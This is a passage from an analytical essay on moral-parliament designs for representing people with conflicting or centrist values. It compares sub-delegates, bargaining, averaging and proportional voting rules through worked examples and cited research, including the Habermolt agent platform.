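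If each sub-delegate had a full vote, Omar would have two votes and a person with one commitment would have one. People would then have a reason to claim inner conflicts. The simple remedy is to fix each person's total at one vote and divide it among their sub-delegates.

However, an equal total can leave a person with divided aims less satisfied than others. *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2018) studies families whose members must all use the same goods but want different things. The published version, *Fairness for multi-self agents* (2023), frames the question in terms of agents with several selves. In one example, three families can spend money on charity or modern art. The first cares only about charity, the second only about art, and the third has members of both kinds. For nobody in the third family to envy another family, it must spend as much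 on charity as the first and as much on art as the second. With €3 in total, the budgets must be €0.75, €0.75 and €1.50, so the divided family gets half the money.

By that standard, Omar has a claim to extra weight. But Bade and Segal-Halevi also consider the fair-share guarantee, which requires only that everyone likes what their family gets at least as much as an equal share of everything. With equal budgets of €1, the first two families each spend all their money on their own favourite good, and the third spends €0.50 on each good. The third family therefore gets exactly an equal share, which meets the guarantee for all its members. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove that, under mild conditions, an efficient division can always meet this guarantee for every member of every family. Once there are three families, it may be impossible to divide the goods efficiently without leaving some member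 envious of another family.

The case for extra weight is also weaker in a parliament, where everyone lives under the same decisions. When other people vote for generous benefits, they serve Omar's first commitment as well, and nobody else gets a better bundle of decisions that he could envy. So there is good reason to give each person one unit.

Even with a fixed total weight, splitting a commitment can change how that weight is divided. Suppose Omar's second commitment is split into two, that people may keep their wages and that people may keep their inheritances. If all his sub-delegates had equal weights, that commitment's combined share would rise from a half to two thirds. My Favourite Theory has a similar counting problem. The designer should instead set a weight for the whole commitment and divide it among the versions, so that each gets a quarter of Omar's total. Newberry and Ord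 likewise see no difference between 90 delegates for utilitarianism and nine for each of ten versions that agree on the question.

Bargaining rules must also keep people from gaining influence by splitting their delegate into sub-delegates. The weighted Nash bargaining rule raises each party's gain to the power of its weight and maximises the product. Splitting a weight of 0.5 into two weights of 0.25 changes nothing if both sub-delegates gain the same amount, because *x*^0.25 × *x*^0.25 = *x*^0.5. But giving every sub-delegate a veto would reward people for describing their commitments in more detail.

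It is harder to tell how many commitments a person has. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that a person's choices alone won't reveal this. Even a researcher who knows how the selves combine their preferences typically can't test a multi-self model without limiting the number of selves, because with enough selves the model can explain almost anything a person does. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, finds that under certain assumptions a model needs at most five selves for each departure from consistent choice. An AI that watched Omar depart from consistency twice could therefore invent as many as ten sub-delegates, none of which he would recognise. Ambrus and Rozen recommend collecting reliable information about the number of selves. For a parliament, that means asking people about their commitments instead of only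 inferring them from behaviour.

### Desires a person rejects

Some desires that drive a person's behaviour may not deserve a sub-delegate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't, and identifies with that wish rather than the craving. An AI that inferred his commitments from his behaviour might give the craving a powerful sub-delegate, which could then trade away things he values for cheaper drugs.

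One remedy is to give sub-delegates only to commitments that the person endorses. Omar would keep both sub-delegates, because he accepts both principles after thinking about them. The addict's craving would have no sub-delegate, though his interest in avoiding pain during withdrawal could still count.

Endorsement can also be partial. In Armstrong's example, people on amusement park rides don't want to be crippled by fear, but they don't want the ride to feel perfectly bland either. In his proposal, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, so a weak wish to be different needn't override a strong desire. Suppose the addict's behaviour suggests a weight of 0.4 for the craving and 0.6 for everything else, and his disapproval cuts the 0.4 to 0.1. The designer should then rescale the weights to add up to one, so that people don't lose voting power by being critical of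 themselves. This gives the craving about 14% of the addict's vote.

People may also disown a commitment because they are ashamed of it or because others have pressed them to. Someone brought up to think ambition sinful might leave her ambition off the list and regret it later. The designer can't decide for her whether the ambition or the shame is more truly hers without relying on the designer's own values. A safer rule would let her exclude a commitment herself, in private, and restore it at any time.

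### Who settles the conflict

An inner committee can also take over a judgment that belongs to the person. If an AI weighs Omar's principles and announces that he really prefers generous benefits, it has answered a question he left open. Armstrong expects people to reject such announcements, partly because they resent having values imposed on them. He suggests involving people in the process.

Levi's account of unresolved conflict suggests a more modest reading of the committee's vote. Omar's committee has to vote because the parliament has to decide something about welfare, but it can vote without settling which principle matters more. It can keep both commitments at their original weights for the next question. Where the stakes are high and there is time, it can ask Omar before voting.

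Giving each of Omar's conflicting commitments its own seat means that no one has to declare what he really wants, but it doesn't leave the decision with him. His sub-delegates take the conflict into the common parliament, where other people's delegates may settle it on terms he never sees.

A minor commitment's influence within the committee also depends on the committee's decision rule. Under majority rule, a commitment with 80% of a person's weight decides every question and the others have no effect, as under hard assignment. An inner lottery would give a minor commitment with the remaining 20% a fifth of the decisions on average, but at random, so a concern for animals might decide a vote on taxes but not the vote on farming. Bargaining can direct the minor commitment's influence to the decisions where it matters most.

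### Habermolt's agents and ambivalent users

*Habermolt* provides some practical evidence about how an AI agent might represent a person whose commitments conflict. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It then writes opinions for particular debates, often without consulting the user again, and ranks statements proposed by the agents. To find the statement with the broadest support, the platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise comparisons.

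The platform's instructions require the agent to begin with a clear claim, forbid phrases such as "on the other hand", and add that it represents "ONE human, not a panel discussion". If the memory contains no clear signal, the agent must report that it has no clear position. Omar's memory would contain two clear signals, so his agent would have to leave one out or report that he had no position, and either answer would be inaccurate. The designers sensibly wanted to keep language models from writing the same balanced summary for everyone, but their rules do not distinguish a vague answer from a real inner conflict.

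The agent must also rank every statement from best to worst, although Levi would say that Omar may have no such ranking. The agent consults both his memory and the opinion it has written, so a one-sided opinion can influence the ranking too. Habermolt in effect gives each user an inner committee, but a language model runs it and doesn't record how it settled the conflict.

Some users noticed that their agents had left out part of their views, which the researchers call "missing dimensions". This was one of three patterns in fifteen criticisms from users. One agent had argued for proprietary AI for safety reasons, but its user wanted it to support open-source models too, with a delayed release. That user may have had a qualified view rather than two conflicting commitments, but the agent's one-sided opinion would be a misrepresentation in either case. The sample is small, and about half of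 the criticisms followed an email that pointed users to actions with a high risk of misrepresentation, so it can't show how common the problem is.

The lack of complaints from other users also does not show that their agents represented them well. Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents had ever revised an opinion. An ambivalent person might never learn that her agent had taken a side.

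Interviews about the topic at hand may make agents' opinions more distinctive. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 within the same debate, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after such an interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and more varied opinions aren't necessarily more accurate.

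The researchers suggest that future interviews could point out when a user contradicts their earlier positions. Omar's agent could show him that two entries in its memory conflict over a welfare proposal, then ask whether to choose one, look for a compromise or present both. Under Habermolt's current design, his answer would update the memory and shape later opinions, but he would have to find and correct earlier opinions himself.

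## How much influence each arrangement gives: a worked comparison

The same person can get everything she wants from a parliament or nothing, depending on the arrangement and the decision rule. Two populations of 100 people show how this happens. The people with mixed values are cross-pressured in the first population and centrists in the second.

### Cross-pressured people under majority vote

The first population has one economic and one social question to settle. Cluster A again wants redistribution and permissive laws, and cluster B wants the opposite.

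| People | Economic question | Social question |
|---|---|---|
| 39 members of A | A's side | A's side |
| 37 members of B | B's side | B's side |
| 16 people like Dana | A's side | B's side |
| 8 people like Eric | B's side | A's side |

If everyone voted directly, A's side would win the economic question by 55 to 45 and B's side would win the social question by 53 to 47. Dana would be on the winning side both times and Eric on the losing side, though a parliament of delegates may decide differently.

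| Arrangement | Economic question, A's side to B's | Social question, A's side to B's | Dana's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard assignment by economic views | 55–45 | 55–45 | 50% |
| Hard assignment by social views | 47–53 | 47–53 | 50% |
| Fractional assignment, half to each delegate | 51–49 | 51–49 | 50% |
| Multiple support, with mixed people accepting both delegates | 51.3–48.7 | 51.3–48.7 | 50% |
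| Choice by issue | 55–45 | 47–53 | 100% |
| Inner committees | 55–45 | 47–53 | 100% |
| Extra delegates for Dana's and Eric's combinations | 55–45 | 47–53 | 100% |
| Sub-delegates with half a vote, each voting only on its own question | 47–41 | 43–45 | 100% |

(The figures for multiple support assume that the Nash product rule divides the seats.)

In the first four rows, two delegates vote for their full programmes, so the delegate with more seats wins both questions. Dana wins one question and loses the other, whichever delegate that is. The members of A and B win both or neither, depending on whether the designer sorts people by their economic or their social views. With even splits, A wins both questions only because it has two more members than B.

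The next three rows show the same result as a vote in person. An inner committee produces this result if Dana's economic commitment decides her economic vote and her social commitment decides her social vote.

The last row has the same winners only by luck. Dana's economic sub-delegate casts half a vote on the economic question and none on the social one, so people with mixed values count for half as much as everyone else. If two members of B joined A, a vote in person would still go to B's side on the social question, by 51 to 49, but the half votes would give it to A's side by 45 to 43. Letting each sub-delegate cast a whole vote on its own question would fix this, and Dana would still have only one vote per question.

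### When a majority loses most of the votes

Deciding each question by majority gives the population the highest possible average agreement rate, which is 54% in this example. It can still leave most people on the losing side most of the time. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives an example with three questions and five voters. With 20 people in place of each voter, it looks like this:

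| People | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Cluster that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A's side | B's side | B's side | B |
| 20 | B's side | A's side | B's side | B |
| 20 | B's side | B's side | A's side | B |
| 40 | A's side | A's side | A's side | A |

On every question, 60 people support A's side. But hard assignment places all 60 people with mixed values with B, because they agree with B on two of the three questions. This gives B's delegate 60 seats, enough to win all three questions. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox.

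The cross-pressured people have reason to prefer hard assignment in this case, because it gives them two of the three decisions and voting question by question gives them one. But the 40 members of A, who win all three decisions when people vote question by question, win none under hard assignment, and the population's average agreement rate drops from 60% to 40%.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same five voters to introduce a related problem. If the parliament put the three majority decisions to a final vote as a package, 60 of the 100 people would reject it, because they disagree with most of it. When everyone considers the questions equally important, there is always a package that matches the majority on more than half of the questions and doesn't lose such a vote. In the example, the parliament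 could follow the majority on the first two questions and overrule it on the third. Then 80 people would get two of the three decisions they want, but the third group of 20 would get none.

This problem can't occur if the majorities average at least 75%. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it also can't occur if every pair of people disagrees on less than about 41% of the questions. A parliament with clusters as opposed as A and B will seldom meet either condition. But with only two equally important questions, the people who win both outnumber those who lose both, unless both votes are tied. Dana's population therefore can't have this problem as long as everyone gives the two questions equal importance.

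### The same people under a lottery

Under proportional chances voting with two full-programme delegates, Dana's agreement rate is 50% however the seats are divided. If A's delegate holds a share *s*, Dana has a chance of *s* on the economic question and 1 − *s* on the social one, so her average is

(*s* + 1 − *s*) ÷ 2 = 1/2.

More accurate membership weights would not change this. If the parliament counts people directly on each question, Dana's chances are 55% and 53%, an average of 54%.

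| People | Two delegates, even splits | People counted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 51% | 51% |
| Members of B | 49% | 49% |
| People like Dana | 50% | 54% |
| People like Eric | 50% | 46% |
| Population average | 50.0% | 50.3% |

Under direct counting, the members of A and B lose no influence overall, because A's members gain four points on the economic question and lose four on the social one, while B's members do the reverse. Dana's gain comes entirely from influence lost by people like Eric, who are fewer.

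The second measure of influence gives a similar result. Under direct counting, one more person like Dana raises her side's chances from 55% to 55.4% on the economic question and from 53% to 53.5% on the social one. With two full-programme delegates, she again has no net effect. With half-vote sub-delegates, she adds a little over a quarter of a percentage point on each question, about half the effect of an extra member of A.

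Eric would win neither question under majority vote, but the lottery gives him a 46% agreement rate. It also lowers the population's average agreement rate from 54% to 50.3%.

If the parliament is dividing money, it can skip the lottery and use the probabilities as budget shares. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way, splitting donations among causes in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend those causes.

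### Trading votes between the two questions

Delegates who can trade may improve on the lottery for their own clusters. With 51 seats, A's delegate has no reason to make a deal under majority vote, but under proportional chances voting both delegates do. Suppose they prioritize different questions, and each values winning its more important question at 3 and the other at 1. Without a deal, A's delegate expects 0.51 × 4 = 2.04 and B's expects 1.96. If each concedes the question it cares less about, both get 3. Both benefit from the deal as long as each holds between 25% and 75% of the seats.

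| Priorities of the delegates | Outcome of the deal | Dana's agreement rate | Eric's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cares most about economics, B about social questions | A's side wins on economics, B's on the social question | 100% | 0% |
| A cares most about social questions, B about economics | B's side wins on economics, A's on the social question | 0% | 100% |

Dana's divided seat gives her no say in which of these deals the delegates make.

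Giving Dana's group its own delegate doesn't fully protect it. Suppose the parliament has four delegates with 39, 37, 16 and 8 seats, decides by majority, and A and B have the second set of priorities. Without trading, Dana wins both questions. But the delegates for A and B, who together hold 76 seats, would both prefer to trade, which would leave Dana with nothing. In a vote between the two packages, the traded one would beat Dana's by 84 to 16, even though a majority supports each part of Dana's package. Baharav and colleagues show that when people disagree about which questions matter most, the packages that can win a majority may be very far from what the majority wants on each question.

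The swap isn't secure either, because Dana's delegate could offer to support A's whole programme. Together they have 55 seats, so A's delegate would win both questions and Dana would win the economic one. But 53 people oppose A's social policy, so Dana's delegate would do better by voting with B's on that question. That brings back the package Dana wants, which A's and B's delegates would again like to overturn. Each package loses to another, so the result depends on which deal becomes binding first.

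Nash bargaining avoids this cycle by selecting a single outcome. Suppose the delegates choose the probability that each side wins each question, everyone gets zero if they fail to agree, and seat shares serve as weights. Dana and Eric care equally about both questions.

| Priorities of A and B | Dana's agreement rate with only two delegates | Dana's agreement rate with her own delegate |
|---|---|---|
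| A economics, B social | 100% | 89% |
| Both questions equally important to everyone | Undetermined | 67% |
| A social, B economics | 0% | 23% |

With equal priorities and two delegates, the rule determines how much each delegate wins in total but not on which question, so Dana could do very well or very badly. If she has her own delegate, she loses a little when the main clusters' priorities happen to suit her, but she can't end up with nothing when they don't, because that would make the product of everyone's gains zero.

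### Centrists on a single scale

The second population is choosing a minimum wage on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 ($15 an hour). B's 45 members want 0, A's 35 members want 1, and 20 people like Carl want 0.5, which is $7.50. The median person is therefore a centrist.

If the designer divides each centrist equally between two delegates, the delegate at 0 has 55 seats and the delegate at 1 has 45. A majority vote then abolishes the minimum wage, although 55 of the 100 people would prefer $7.50 to none. Hard assignment is even less predictable, because the centrists are equally far from both delegates. Putting them all in B gives the delegate at 0 a majority of 65 to 35, while putting them in A gives the delegate at 1 a majority of 55 to 45.

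| Decision rule | Two delegates with 55 and 45 seats | Three delegates with 45, 20 and 35 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes in a single ballot | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote between each pair of options | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest total score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Proportional lottery | 55% chance of 0, 45% chance of 1 | 45% chance of 0, 20% of 0.5, 35% of 1 |
| Averaging | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Nash bargaining, with zero for everyone if talks fail | 0.45 | 0.5 |

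The table assumes that a person's satisfaction is 1 minus the distance between the outcome and her ideal. Adding up these scores is a form of range voting, in which voters score each option and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord point out that maximising expected choiceworthiness, the main rival to the moral parliament, amounts to range voting without bargaining. With two delegates, this rule does no better for centrists than majority vote, because the outcome moves all the way to the side with more seats.

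A centrist delegate doesn't always help, either. In a single ballot where each delegate supports its favourite, 0 still wins with 45 votes. The centrists benefit only if the parliament compares options in pairs, or if the delegate at 1 realises that it can't win and supports 0.5 instead.

Under the lottery, the average outcome is 0.45 in both columns, but Carl does worse without his own delegate. With two delegates, the outcome is always 0.5 away from what he wants. A third reduces the average distance to 0.4 because it gives his position a 20% chance of winning. The average distance for members of A and B doesn't change, so they have no reason to object.

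### Why averaging hides the choice of clusters

Averaging gives 0.45, or $6.75, whether the parliament counts people directly or divides the centrists equally. It gives the same result under any hard assignment, provided each delegate takes the mean position of its members. If all 20 centrists join B, its 65 members average 0.154, and the parliament's average is

0.65 × 0.154 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45.

If they join A instead, its 55 members average 0.818, and 0.55 × 0.818 is again 0.45. Sorting people by the first letter of their names would also give 0.45. A delegate's seat share is its number of members divided by the population, and its position is the sum of their positions divided by the number of members. Multiplying the two cancels the number of members, so each cluster contributes the sum of its members' positions divided by the population.

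The result extends to fractional assignment if each person's weight in the parliament also determines how much she affects a delegate's position. It also holds for Dana. Suppose the designer sorts the first population by economic views. On a scale where 1 is A's social position, the average is 39 ÷ 55 = 0.71 for A's delegate and 8 ÷ 45 = 0.18 for B's. The weighted average of the two is 0.47, the same as the population's average.

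The invariance fails if delegates keep their original positions. With delegates fixed at 0 and 1, assigning the centrists wholly to one cluster gives a result of 0.35 or 0.55, depending on the cluster. Even splits still represent Carl accurately but not Dana, whose half seats count as 0.5 on each question instead of 1 and 0. In her population, these half seats move the economic result from 0.55 to 0.51 and the social result from 0.47 to 0.51.

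Under averaging, one more centrist moves the outcome by only 0.0005, while one more person at 1 moves it by about 0.0054. Carl has less effect because the result is already close to his ideal. A designer who looked only at this effect might conclude that averaging gives his values too little weight.

Bargaining can bring the outcome all the way to the centre. With two delegates, Nash bargaining maximises

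(1 − *x*)^0.55 × *x*^0.45,

which is largest at *x* = 0.45. A centrist delegate adds a factor that falls on both sides of 0.5:

(1 − *x*)^0.45 × (1 − |*x* − 0.5|)^0.20 × *x*^0.35.

This is largest at exactly 0.5. To keep the bargain there, the centrists must number at least twice the difference between the two outer groups. That difference is ten, so twenty centrists are just enough. If one centrist moved to 0, the bargain would fall to about 0.49.

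The result also depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose the fallback is the proportional lottery instead of zero satisfaction for everyone. B's members then expect a satisfaction of 0.55 without a deal, so they will reject any outcome above 0.45. A's members expect 0.45, so they will reject any outcome below 0.45. The only acceptable compromise is 0.45, with or without a centrist delegate. Carl still benefits from the deal, because his satisfaction rises from 0.6 under the three-way lottery to 0.95.

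### Averaging people's values instead of their answers

The invariance applies to averaging positions on a question. AI researchers sometimes instead average the importance that people attach to different features of a case. The AI then uses the averaged weights to score and rank every case, for example when choosing who receives donated food. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that this can leave a minority with no influence.

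Suppose 60 people want to give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 want to give it −1. The average is +0.2. A ranking depends only on which case scores higher, so a weight of +0.2 produces the same rankings as +1, and the 40 people lose every time.

Their alternative, the angular mean, treats each person's set of weights as a direction. It picks the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to everyone's, counting each group by its size. With at least two features and two groups pointing in opposite directions, the 60–40 split gives a direction 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two scoring rules that differ by a given angle agree on

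1 − angle ÷ 180°

of all pairs. The majority therefore agrees with 60% of the rankings and the minority with 40%. The researchers prove that, under this assumption about the cases, the angular mean always gives each group an agreement rate at least equal to its share of the population.

Both kinds of average strongly favour Dana in her population. Suppose A's members assign +1 to both an economic and a social feature, while B's members assign −1 to both. Dana assigns +1 to the economic feature and −1 to the social one, and Eric assigns −1 to the economic feature and +1 to the social one.

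| People | Share of population | Agreement with the ordinary average | Agreement with the angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Members of B | 37% | 42% | 41% |
| People like Dana | 16% | 92% | 91% |
| People like Eric | 8% | 8% | 9% |

The members of A and B nearly cancel out, so the people with mixed values largely determine the direction. If A had 50 members and B had 26, Dana's agreement with the ordinary average would fall to 60%. Her influence depends on the two main clusters being almost evenly balanced, which a designer would not want to rely on.

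The two methods performed about equally well on three sets of real preferences, because people's weights were already similar. The angular mean was much more proportional only when the researchers selected groups with sharper disagreements. A rule that could adjust its rankings from one batch of cases to the next did even better, so using one fixed set of weights makes the results worse.

### Rules that keep count over many decisions

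In a long series of decisions, a voting rule can take earlier results into account. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of 60% of raters who dislike emojis in an AI's answers and 40% who enjoy them. If developers combine the ratings for each prompt separately, the majority always wins and the AI never uses an emoji. If they keep track of which raters have already got their way, about 40% of the answers could include emojis.

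*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) sets out the model behind this idea. In each round, people approve one or more of the available options, and a voting rule selects one. A person's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which she approves of the decision, and her agreement rate is that number divided by the total number of rounds. The paper lists the moral parliament as one possible use, since a voting rule of this kind could simulate bargaining that is hard to specify exactly.

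Under their strongest guarantee, if a share α of the people approve of a common option in a share β of the rounds, at least one of them must approve of at least α × β of all decisions, rounded down to a whole number of rounds. The 16 people like Dana agree with each other every time, so they are entitled to 16% of the decisions, but they already do much better than that. The guarantee matters more to the eight people like Eric, who lose every vote under majority rule and are entitled to 8%.

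Three rules offer different combinations of protection and practicality:

- Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which gives less credit for each further decision a person wins, meets the full guarantee but needs to know all the questions and votes in advance.
- The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone an equal budget to spend on decisions she approves. It needs to know only the number of rounds, but its guarantee covers only groups that agree in every round.
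- Phragmén's rule needs no information about the future. It protects groups that agree in only some rounds, but it may satisfy different members at different times, so that no single member wins as often as the full guarantee requires.

Suppose Dana's population faces 50 economic and 50 social questions, and everyone takes the same side as before. PAV gives A's side 34 of the economic questions and B's side 33 of the social ones.

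| People | Majority on each question | Lottery, on average | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Members of B | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| People like Dana | 100 | 54 | 67 |
| People like Eric | 0 | 46 | 33 |

Members of A and B disagree on everything, so their wins always add up to 100, as do Dana's and Eric's. PAV divides each 100 almost exactly in proportion to the sizes of the two groups, 39 to 37 and 16 to 8. Dana does better than under the lottery because people like her outnumber people like Eric by two to one. PAV gives her the same 67% as Nash bargaining with equal priorities, since over many decisions the two rules maximise nearly the same thing.

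Phragmén's rule makes decisions one at a time. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule divides among the people who approve of the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load as low as possible, which favours people who haven't won much. If economic and social questions alternate, starting with an economic one, Dana wins the first six. By then the people like Eric still have no load, and they win the seventh and eighth. After ten questions, Dana has won eight, Eric two, and the members of A and B five each.

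Choosing each round's winner without knowing the later rounds can disadvantage groups that will stop agreeing. In slides for a talk on the same subject, Peters gives an example with four voters and four rounds. Two voters approve the same option in every round. The other two share an option in the first two rounds but want different things in the last two. PAV lets the second pair win the first two rounds and the first pair the last two, so everyone wins twice. Phragmén's rule gives the first and third rounds to the first pair. By the fourth round, the other two voters no longer share an option, so one of them wins only once overall.

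These rules help people like Dana only if they count individuals, or models of individuals. If PAV counts only two full-programme delegates with 51 and 49 seats, A's delegate wins 51 of the 100 decisions, but PAV scores every set of 51 equally. Dana wins 99 times if A's delegate wins all the economic questions and one social one, but only once if it wins all the social questions and one economic one.

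Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should endanger when it can't avoid an accident. There were too few answers per person to model individuals, so they fitted one model for each of 197 countries and used these models to cast votes in 100 rounds. They also trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, and 0 means that the results satisfied every country's modelled preferences equally.

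| Method | Average agreement rate | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Most approved option in each round | 59% | 0.34 |
| Single model trained on all countries | 58% | 0.35 |
| PAV | 51% | 0.16 |
| Phragmén's rule | 49% | 0.18 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 47% | 0.14 |

The single model made the same choice as the most-approved rule in 84% of rounds, so training on balanced data did not produce balanced decisions. The proportional rules roughly halved the inequality but lowered average agreement by eight to twelve percentage points. The researchers had chosen dilemmas that divided the countries, because their models mostly agreed on randomly generated ones. In data from American elections, where the same ballot covered many offices and local questions, PAV reduced inequality while barely lowering average agreement.

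A proportional rule also treats every decision as equally important, so Dana could win 67 minor questions and lose the 33 she cares about most. Chandak and colleagues suggest letting people weight the questions as one possible extension, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate. People can already sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any proportional rule in this model, and whoever sets the order of the questions can influence the results of rules that decide them one at a time.

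### Which results depend on the decision rule

The table compares dividing a mixed person equally between A and B with giving her group its own delegate. It shows Dana's agreement rate or, under averaging, how close the results are to what she wants, and the average distance between the outcome and Carl's ideal.

| Decision rule | Dana, divided equally | Dana, own delegate | Carl, divided equally | Carl, own delegate |
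|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote between pairs of options, no trading | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proportional lottery, no trading | 50% | 54% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Averaging | 50% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nash bargaining, with zero for everyone if talks fail | 0% to 100% | 23% to 89% | 0.05 | 0 |

If both delegates vote for their full programmes and do not trade, the 50% in Dana's first column holds for any division of seats, so estimating her membership weights more accurately cannot raise it. If the delegates bargain, her figure could be higher or lower than 50%.

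Carl's results depend mainly on whether the rule can produce an outcome between the two delegates' positions. Averaging and bargaining can, so dividing him equally between the delegates leaves him at most slightly worse off. Majority vote and the lottery can produce such an outcome only if he has his own delegate.

Dana's 100% under majority vote is the figure in the table most sensitive to small changes in the population, because it requires her side to have a majority on both questions. If six people like her joined B, B's side would win the economic question by 51 to 49, and her agreement rate would fall to 50%. Under the lottery, the same change would lower her rate only from 54% to 51%.
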